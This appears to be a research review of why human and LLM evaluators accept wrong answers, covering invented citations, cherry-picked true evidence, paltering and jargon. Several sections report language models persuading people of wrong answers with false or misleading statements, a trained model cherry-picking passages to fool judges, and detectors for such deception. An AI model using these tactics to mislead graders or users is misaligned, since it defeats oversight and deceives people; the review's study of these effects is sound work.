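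A flaw in the logic should be easier to notice than a false fact, because the reader needs no outside information to spot it. Danry and colleagues found some support for this. When a wrong explanation didn't logically support its verdict, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when it did. But they also believed true headlines 0.31 points less, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. If they had noticed the flaw in the argument that a true headline was false, they should have believed the headline more.

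Explanations can also help people recognize doubtful answers if the wording reflects the model's confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the probabilities that the models gave their own answers separated right from wrong fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The judgments of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people judged the answers better. Their own answers to the exam questions were still no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the correct one.

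An explanation can hinder evaluators even when they have the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF. Those who also had an LLM's explanation relied on the answers more, and trusted the AI more, than those who had only the PDF, though they didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the PDF. They were also slightly less accurate than those with only the PDF when the answers were lists or summaries, which take the most reading to verify.

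## Do citations, statistics and invented evidence get wrong answers accepted?

In most experiments, citations raise people's trust slightly, but there is much less evidence on whether they make people accept wrong answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, citations and statistics generally made explanations more trusted. Unlike confident wording or length, a citation gives the evaluator something to check, but people seldom open citations and may not notice a broken or irrelevant one.

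### What an evaluator has to check

Take the wrong answer "Goldfish forget things after about three seconds." A model could back up this myth in at least four ways:

| Evidence in the answer | Example | What the evaluator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Real source that supports the claim | A magazine article that repeats the myth | Open it, find the passage and decide whether the magazine is reliable |
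| Real source that doesn't support it | A genuine paper on goldfish eyesight | Open it and read enough to see that it doesn't cover memory |
| Invented source | "Hartmann and Osei (2014) trained 212 goldfish to respond to a light, and they forgot it within 3.1 seconds" | Search for the study and decide when to give up |
| Unsourced statistic | "87% of goldfish forget within three seconds" | Look for a source without an author or title to go on |

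Without the invented study, the answer makes a single claim, which a grader can test by looking up research on goldfish memory. The study adds a method, a sample size and a result, so a grader may feel that someone has already checked the claim. The same search would still expose the error, and the grader wouldn't need to trace the study. Finding that the study is fake wouldn't prove the answer wrong, because a model could attach the same study to the correct answer that goldfish remember things for weeks.

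Invented citations now take up courts' time, because someone has to check the citations in each filing and courts must then hold hearings and decide on sanctions. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a judge who said that fabricated citations had taken up "excessive time". It also reports that one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts include only the citations that someone caught, so they can't show how often invented ones are accepted.

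### Do citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer's content, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

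Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In their regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but by a rough calculation 0.13 is only slightly more than one standard error. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

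Li and Aral (2025) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 Americans nine answers collected from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so a bad link probably removed no more than about half of the gain. They describe this as trust in hallucinated references, but the other links in each answer still worked, so someone who opened one of those would have found nothing wrong.

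Neither experiment selected answers for being wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some of the answers were wrong, some of them badly, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had other indicators, such as a confidence rating, and some had neither.

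Source icons made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the answers were, after correction for multiple comparisons. With roughly 530 people in each of the two relevant groups, the experiment could have missed an effect of a tenth of a point on its five-point scale. The answers were screenshots, so nobody could open the sources. People rated right answers (3.78) only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.63), so the wrong answers were already fairly convincing without citations.

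### Votes for answers with more citations

Visitors to Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, tend to vote for answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12,000 votes from March to May 2025, using the same kind of regression that LMSYS used to adjust for style. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so an answer with one normalised unit more citations than an otherwise equal answer would win about 55% of votes.

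To test whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers used an LLM to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. When citations were irrelevant, models had sometimes cited a loosely related page or drawn a conclusion that went slightly beyond the page.

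Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence people. Their data are consistent with this but only correlational. Answers with more citations of either kind probably also make more claims, so people may have been voting for the extra content. As on Chatbot Arena, the votes also measure preference rather than correctness.

In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers judged answers to scientific questions, the number of citations had less influence than on Search Arena, and voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more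 varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, researchers also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, a flaw that readers can see without opening the sources.

These voters had access to the cited sources and were judging scientific work, which may explain the difference. More citations don't always make an answer more attractive, at least to people who know how to use them.

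### How often people open the sources

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. In related interviews, one participant said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush.

Measured rates of citation checking are low. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation on only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Even that figure is generous, because it counts hovering over a citation to see its web address. Hovering can reveal that a link is about a completely different subject, but not that a relevant-looking page fails to support the claim.

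Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. The sample is tiny, but these students had been told to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer may well check less.

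Such low rates make a single bad link hard to catch. If each answer has five links and one is bad, someone who checks one random link in a tenth of answers will check the bad link in only 2% of all answers.

People who check sources seem to benefit. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, though they still relied on some wrong ones. Ding and colleagues found that when people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). This may be partly because people were more likely to check answers they trusted less.

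### How models respond to claims with citations

The largest test of how citations affect language models is AuthorityBench, which Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) introduced in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Its 220,564 prompts pair both true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with both real and invented citations. Each citation gives an author, a publication and a year. The researchers also tested every claim without a citation.

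Seven models responded to these prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then labelled each response as hallucinated or not, with access to the correct answer. Khurana and colleagues report that invented citations raised the hallucination rate for true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. They interpret these hallucinations as models denying correct facts, so the figure is not evidence that fake references get false claims accepted.

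| Model | Hallucination rate on true claims with an invented citation | Change from no citation | Change on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 points | Rose |
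| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 points | No clear change |

On false claims, invented citations lowered the hallucination rate in three models and raised it in three others, by at most 4.6 points. The three models that improved on false claims also had the largest increases in hallucination rate on true ones. If a hallucination means denying a true claim or accepting a false one, these models became more likely to reject any claim with an invented citation, whether or not it was true. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors of both kinds, so they became worse at telling true claims from false ones. FalseCite, an earlier benchmark that tested three models on false claims only, found that invented citations consistently increased hallucination.

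Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but their figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 42.2% of false claims without citations, and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19.4%, both higher than their rates in the table.

Real citations also raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models. The increase was as high as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini, so most of that model's increase with invented citations didn't depend on the citation being fake. But the real citations for general-knowledge claims came from unrelated papers in the other three fields, and it might be reasonable to doubt an everyday fact that a prompt attributes to a medical journal. Invented citations also did the most damage on general knowledge, where hallucination rates on true claims reached 78%.

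Citations had the least effect on legal claims, and the effect was often not significant. The researchers suggest that the distinctive style of legal citations may make models more careful. Low error rates on legal claims also left less room for improvement. A model that is little affected by legal citations in a prompt may still invent them in its own answers. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 produced hallucinated citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o.

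Hallucination rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers of publication prestige, with no consistent trend from low to high. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the safest for six.

These results don't directly measure how models grade answers, because the AuthorityBench models wrote free responses to a prompt instead of grading someone else's. Qwen3-8B then decided whether those responses were sound. Since it also had information about the source, it may have marked down some responses for treating an invented study as real, even if they got the claim right.

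### LLM judges with and without the source

Hou and colleagues had four AI judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B) compare the same pairs of answers as the SciArena researchers, though this tested preferences rather than correctness. When an answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied, its chance of winning rose by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times the effect on the researchers. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they couldn't check whether varied sources were also relevant. Their instructions asked them to consider "appropriate use of citations", which may have encouraged them to reward variety.

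The number of citations affected the four judges differently. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations, Skywork-Critic was 12.8 points less likely to choose it and Llama was 2.1 points less likely. The other two showed no significant preference. All four are older open-weight models.

Judges can also respond to a claim of authority without a reference. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as written by an ordinary person, and both over answers from an unknown source. The judge had no way to confirm the label, as with the claims of an expert check in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

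A judge given the cited page can check whether it supports a claim, instead of rating the whole answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses LLM judges this way, calibrated against human review, to assess the content retrieved from each source. This should catch citations to real papers that don't address the claim, and a failed retrieval is at least a warning that a source may not exist.

Checking sources this way costs more than reading the answer alone. Miroyan and colleagues limited their check to about 800 of their 24,000 conversations because the LLM calls were expensive and some pages were hard to retrieve. Checking the source also wouldn't catch the goldfish myth if the cited magazine did repeat it. For an unsourced statistic, like the made-up economic figures that persuaded a grader in Wen and colleagues' study, there is no cited page to retrieve, so the judge would have to search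 for evidence itself.

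## Can true statements alone make a wrong answer convincing?

An evaluator can confirm every sentence against its source and still accept a wrong answer if the answer relies on selective truth, which means making only accurate statements but omitting facts that would reverse the conclusion. Suppose someone asks whether a drug shortens colds, and a chatbot answers yes because three trials found that patients recovered faster. The chatbot describes those trials accurately but doesn't mention seven equally good trials that found no benefit.

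Human and AI fact-checkers often split an answer into claims and compare each one with its source. All three pieces of the chatbot's evidence would pass this check. The error is in concluding "yes" from those trials, and nothing in the three trial reports reveals it. To find it, a checker has to look for evidence that the answer doesn't cite. The omission need not be deliberate, since a search tool could have returned the three positive trials first.

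### What three trials out of ten are worth

Let A be the hypothesis that the drug doesn't work and B the hypothesis that it does, and suppose the reader starts out undecided. Each trial has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means that its result is twice as probable if the hypothesis it favours is true. If the trials are independent, their ratios multiply, so all ten together give

$$\frac{2^7}{2^3} = 2^4 = 16$$

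or odds of 16 to 1 for A. A reader who sees only the three trials for B, and treats them as a fair sample, reaches 2³ = 8 to 1 for B. The first reader is 94% sure that the drug doesn't work, and the second is 89% sure that it does.

A reader who suspects selection can do better. If the reader knows there were ten trials and the chatbot would have cited every one that favoured B, the seven missing trials must all favour A. The reader can then work out, without seeing them, that the odds are 16 to 1 for A. In general, if m trials are missing, the odds for B are $2^{3-m}$ to 1, so three missing trials cancel the three cited ones.

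The economist Paul Milgrom made a similar argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) about a seller who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A seller with the best possible news will reveal it, so buyers take silence as a sign of something worse. That gives a seller with slightly less good news a reason to reveal it too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller with the next-best news. In the end only the worst news stays hidden, and buyers can infer it from the seller's silence.

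The argument weakens if the chatbot had room for only three citations. It would then have cited three trials even if all ten had favoured B, so the reader learns only that at least three did. A likelihood ratio of 2 arises if each trial points to the truth with probability 2/3. In that case

$$\frac{P(\text{at least 3 of 10 favour B}\mid \text{B})}{P(\text{at least 3 of 10 favour B}\mid \text{A})} = \frac{0.997}{0.701} \approx 1.4$$

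The three hand-picked trials are therefore weaker evidence than a single trial picked at random. But to make either correction, the reader has to know roughly how much evidence exists and which side the writer was trying to support, and chatbot users often know neither.

### Judging answers from chosen quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people judge answers from quotations that someone else picked. They used long stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Freelance writers argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, and backed each argument with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and $0.10 for a right one.

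The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could click on a quotation to see it in the story, confirm that it was genuine and read the lines around it. With only the story, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations for both answers raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the written arguments as well lowered it slightly, to between 68% and 72%.

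Genuine quotations helped, but judges still chose the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. They saw quotations for both sides, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with quotations selected by only one side. Each extra quotation raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 points when judges could also see the arguments. This is roughly what one would expect if judges treated the quotations as a fair sample and counted them.

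For one question in the follow-up study, checking quotations would not be enough to rule out the wrong answer. The question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The line is genuine but doesn't identify the masters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge would have to read the rest of it to be sure.

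In that follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers also rebutted each other's arguments, using further quotations. A rebuttal could in principle supply whatever the first argument had left out. The 16 judges were the most accurate half of a larger group. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
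|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences was significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to encourage abstaining, wrong choices fell to 13–14%, but judges abstained on 20–26% of questions.

Results with LLM judges have been more encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that these judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger, even when the debaters could not reply to each other. A model trained without an opponent may learn to cherry-pick real passages to support a wrong answer, as one did in Wen and colleagues' study.

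### Misleading people with the truth

Psychologists call the deliberate version of this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, where someone stays silent. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested it in face-to-face negotiations, with 80 students as sellers of a piece of land. The sellers knew that the land was worth at most $44 million for housing but over $60 million for commercial development. The buyers, who worked for the researchers, secretly planned commercial development. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask the buyers directly about their plans.

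| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A palter: "We have only ever developed residential property before" | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie: the plan is residential | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true but evasive reply worked about as well as the lie, though with roughly 27 sellers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. By Milgrom's reasoning, the sellers should have noticed that the buyer hadn't answered the question, since a buyer who planned housing would have said so. Hardly any did. Until they learned the truth, the sellers also trusted the paltering buyers as much as the honest ones. Readers have more time to notice an evasion, so text may mislead them less easily.

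Harvard investigators later concluded that co-author Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say she did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

News headlines can mislead in the same way. In a 2024 study, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how vaccine stories on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed people headlines from 130 stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 links that circulated in early 2021.

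According to the summary in CIDRAP's *Study*, sceptical stories that fact-checkers hadn't flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation, a 46-fold difference. The most-viewed story, headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. According to the article itself, the cause of death was uncertain.

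These are predictions about intentions, and "unflagged" isn't quite the same as "true". More importantly, the 46-fold difference comes from how many people saw each kind of story. Flagged falsehoods made up only 0.3% of views but were more persuasive per view, which is the more relevant measure for a person judging a single chatbot answer. Still, headlines suggesting the vaccine was dangerous lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, whether or not the headlines were true.

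### When a model is free to lie

Models arguing for wrong answers seem to use true but misleading statements often, but they seldom rely on them alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

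In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against a correct answer that people had given with 95% confidence on average. It changed the minds of 42% of them, while a message that only named the wrong answer changed 17%. Across the four experiments, when people disagreed with the model on their first or last question, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was defending the right answer and 71% if it was defending the wrong one. This gap was close to zero for people who had been only 50% confident, presumably because they knew too little to notice what was wrong or missing.

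Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. It counted statements as misleading if they were technically true but encouraged the wrong conclusion.

| Advisor | Conversations with false statements | Conversations with misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
| Models, all conversations | 51% | 37% |
| Models defending a right answer | 7% | 5% |
| Models defending a wrong answer | 94% | 68% |
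| People, all conversations | 49% | 25% |

Only 51 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without any false ones. Even if the advisor was defending a wrong answer in all 51, they would make up only about 3% of the conversations in which it did so. But this is weak evidence about whether true statements would have been enough. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to lie, so they had no reason to avoid it, and some of the wrong answers had almost no true facts in their favour. One question was when a jar is half full if its contents double every day and fill it on day 10. A model that expects someone to check its facts would have more reason to stick to true ones.

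When a conversation contained misleading statements, the odds that the model would persuade someone who disagreed were 1.58 times as high, after adjustment for other tactics. False statements had no significant association with persuasion, perhaps because nearly every conversation in which the model defended a wrong answer contained some. The data are observational, though, and misleading statements in the model's opening message didn't significantly predict persuasion.

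The labels for misleading statements are also the least reliable in the study. When two researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on this category was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the other categories ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. When defending wrong answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66%, while the two made false statements at almost the same rate. This might mean that newer models mislead more skilfully, but Jones and colleagues tested the labels only on conversations with GPT-4.5.

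### Detecting what an answer leaves out

True statements can also mislead language models. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly unaided and added a passage that was true but didn't apply to the question. On average, this led the models to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for a false passage. Five of the models had rates between 16% and 26%, while the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, reached 73%. Even when the other five had separately judged that the passage didn't apply, they gave the wrong answer 7% to 19% of the time.

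Most lie detectors aren't designed to catch misleading answers that contain only true statements. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to find statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading but true ones. A model that cites three real trials and omits seven others might believe everything it said about the three.

Detectors struggle when most of a dishonest account is true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) applied an existing language-model detector to accounts in which people had embedded lies among truthful details. In earlier work, the detector had caught 78% of deceptive statements and wrongly flagged 19% of truthful ones. On the new accounts it caught 35% and wrongly flagged 24%, so its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.65 to 0.32. A misleading account with no lies would give such a detector even less to detect.

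Fact-checking models have a related difficulty with half-true claims, which some of the evidence supports and some undermines. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) found that these claims were hard even for its best models, whose attention was spread across the conflicting evidence.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because the model doesn't have the relevant evidence. In *RCMN* (2026), models saw a public message and some context. They could often tell how readers would interpret the message and what its author intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by leaving information out. *RCMN* concludes that such judgments often require evidence about what is missing. In the cold-drug example, a judge would need a list of all ten trials or would have to search for the missing seven itself.

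## Does technical jargon impress evaluators?

Jargon makes an answer harder to check, because an evaluator who doesn't understand a claim can't easily look for evidence against it. It could also make the answer more convincing, if the evaluator takes technical language as a sign of expertise. The evidence for this second effect is mixed. Adding irrelevant scientific information can make a bad explanation more satisfying to people without training in the subject, but needlessly long words can make a writer seem less intelligent.

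### The Dr. Fox lecture

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor pose as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The actor lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of research on the lecture, reports that the researchers distorted a popular article on game theory by adding invented terms, false inferences and contradictions. The actor spoke for an hour, with lively gestures and jokes, and then led a half-hour discussion.

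One group heard the lecture live and two others watched it on film. The audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. According to the magazine *Significance*, everyone in the live audience said the lecturer had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said his material was well organised. Armstrong (1980) says in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that none of the 55 realised the lecture was nonsense.

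The study can't show that jargon caused these ratings. There was no second lecture for comparison, so the actor's charm or supposed credentials could explain them just as well. The questionnaire was also weak. It included questions such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and used enough examples. A commenter in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online forum discussion, points out that people could honestly praise a meaningless talk on most of these points. No question covered whether listeners had understood the lecture, and written comments such as "Too intellectual a presentation" suggest that some hadn't.

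Naftulin and colleagues concluded that the audience had an illusion of having learned, but they didn't measure learning or ask people whether they had learned anything. Ware acknowledged this a year later when he and a colleague ran a better experiment.

### Ratings and learning

Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he delivered each version either expressively or flatly. In the versions with fewer points, he filled the time with irrelevant stories and circular discussion. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, with no introduction of the speaker, then rated it and took a 26-question test.

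| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was expressive, cutting the lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered test scores by about 0.7 standard deviations but ratings by only 0.3. The fall in ratings wasn't statistically significant, but with about 35 students per group, the true fall could be anything from zero to about 11 rating points, so students may have partly noticed the missing content. When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture clearly above the medium one.

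Expressive delivery also raised test scores, so the higher ratings were partly deserved. Students scored 9.5 on average after either an expressive lecture that covered 4 points or a flat one that covered 26. Ware and Williams recognised that some of this benefit may have come from students trying harder on the test.

Strømsø describes follow-ups that complicate the result. In a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 such studies, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while content affected learning much more than ratings. Marsh and Ware reanalysed the original data the same year, splitting the overall rating into separate qualities. They found that expressiveness affected only how enthusiastic the lecturer seemed to students, while content affected how knowledgeable he seemed. Among students who expected money for correct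 test answers, only content had an effect.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the 1973 film to several groups of students, who again rated it highly. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that it made no difference when the researchers dropped the speaker's credentials, reversed the wording of the questions and warned students against agreeing automatically. But when asked whether they had learned anything, most students said no. Kurtz says almost all of them did, whereas Strømsø reports that about 30% felt they had learned something. Students who had studied game theory recognised the content as meaningless but still found Dr. Fox entertaining.

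A high rating for Dr. Fox usually didn't mean that a student believed he had taught them anything. The experiments also provide little evidence about jargon, because they varied his delivery and content but not his vocabulary.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) isolated scientific language better in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They described 18 psychological phenomena and wrote a good and a bad explanation for each. The bad ones were circular, mostly restating the phenomenon. Each explanation appeared either alone or with a statement about the brain that added nothing to its logic. Readers rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3. The average ratings from 81 adults without neuroscience training were:

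| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.89 points and of good ones by only 0.04, so the gap between them shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. These readers seem to have become worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, because if they had only become more generous, both ratings should have risen by similar amounts.

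Twenty-two students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course also preferred explanations with neuroscience, and still did at the end of the semester. Among the 48 experts, irrelevant neuroscience did not raise the ratings of bad explanations and lowered the ratings of good ones, presumably because the experts could see that it was irrelevant.

Explanations with neuroscience were also longer, which could have accounted for some of their appeal. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. They also compared neuroscience jargon with plain references to the brain and found no difference. The appeal therefore seems to come more from the idea that the brain explains behaviour than from technical vocabulary.

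*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) replicated the basic effect with college students. But the neuroscience raised ratings of good explanations as well as bad ones, which looks more like leniency than a loss of ability to tell them apart. Irrelevant neuroscience was also more appealing than irrelevant material from other sciences, including prestigious ones such as physics, which is another reason to doubt that just any technical-sounding text would work as well.

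A related 2008 finding, that a brain image made an accompanying article more credible, mostly failed to replicate. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, in which the image had little or no influence.

In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments on text and images and found that adding neuroscience had a small but statistically reliable effect on people's judgments. The effect varied a great deal between studies. It was stronger for text than for images, and when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Grading an answer as right or wrong is closer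 to giving a verdict than to rating satisfaction, so the effect on graders may well be smaller than Weisberg and colleagues' figures suggest.

### Equations and long words

Mathematics can impress readers even when it makes no sense. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. To one abstract he added a sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense there. Readers tended to judge the research with the equation as better, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

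Armstrong looked at difficult prose without added mathematics. He took the concluding sections of four management papers, one of them his own, and rewrote them to be easier to read without changing the content. For two papers he also wrote a harder version. He measured difficulty with the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

$$G = 0.4\,(S + W)$$

Here S is the average number of words per sentence and W is the percentage of words with three or more syllables. Thirty-two management academics then rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

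| Paper | Easy version | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The academics rated the easy versions significantly lower. Armstrong took this as modest support for the idea that unintelligible writing earns prestige, but both hard versions scored slightly below the originals. More than half of the total gap between the easy and original versions came from one paper. The easy versions were also much simpler than anything in the easiest journals, so they may have seemed out of place. Armstrong also found that management journals with harder prose had more prestige (a correlation of 0.67 across ten journals), but prestigious journals may publish work on harder subjects.

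Daniel Oppenheimer found that long words can make readers think less of a writer in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). When he replaced words in applicants' personal statements with longer synonyms, readers became less willing to admit the applicants to graduate school. Clumsy substitutions could explain that result, so in another experiment he replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simpler version thought the author more intelligent.

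Oppenheimer's explanation was processing fluency, the same ease of reading that makes statements seem truer. Long words are harder to process, and readers hold this against the writer. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect. Readers did not blame the writer when the print was obviously faint because the printer was low on toner.

These findings are compatible if technical language impresses readers only when it seems to add content. Oppenheimer's long synonyms made the same claims harder to read. But Eriksson's equation suggested that the researchers had built a mathematical model, and Weisberg and colleagues' neuroscience suggested that someone had found a mechanism in the brain. A reader who couldn't assess these additions might reasonably count them in the work's favour. This would also explain why trained readers, who could assess them, weren't impressed.

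This explanation fits Armstrong's results less well, since he tried to keep the content constant and the academics still preferred the originals to the easy versions. Readers may also expect a certain level of difficulty in each kind of writing and penalise text that is harder or easier than that. The results could also differ because Oppenheimer's readers judged a person, whereas Eriksson's and Armstrong's judged research. No experiment described here tested these explanations separately.

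### Jargon in AI answers

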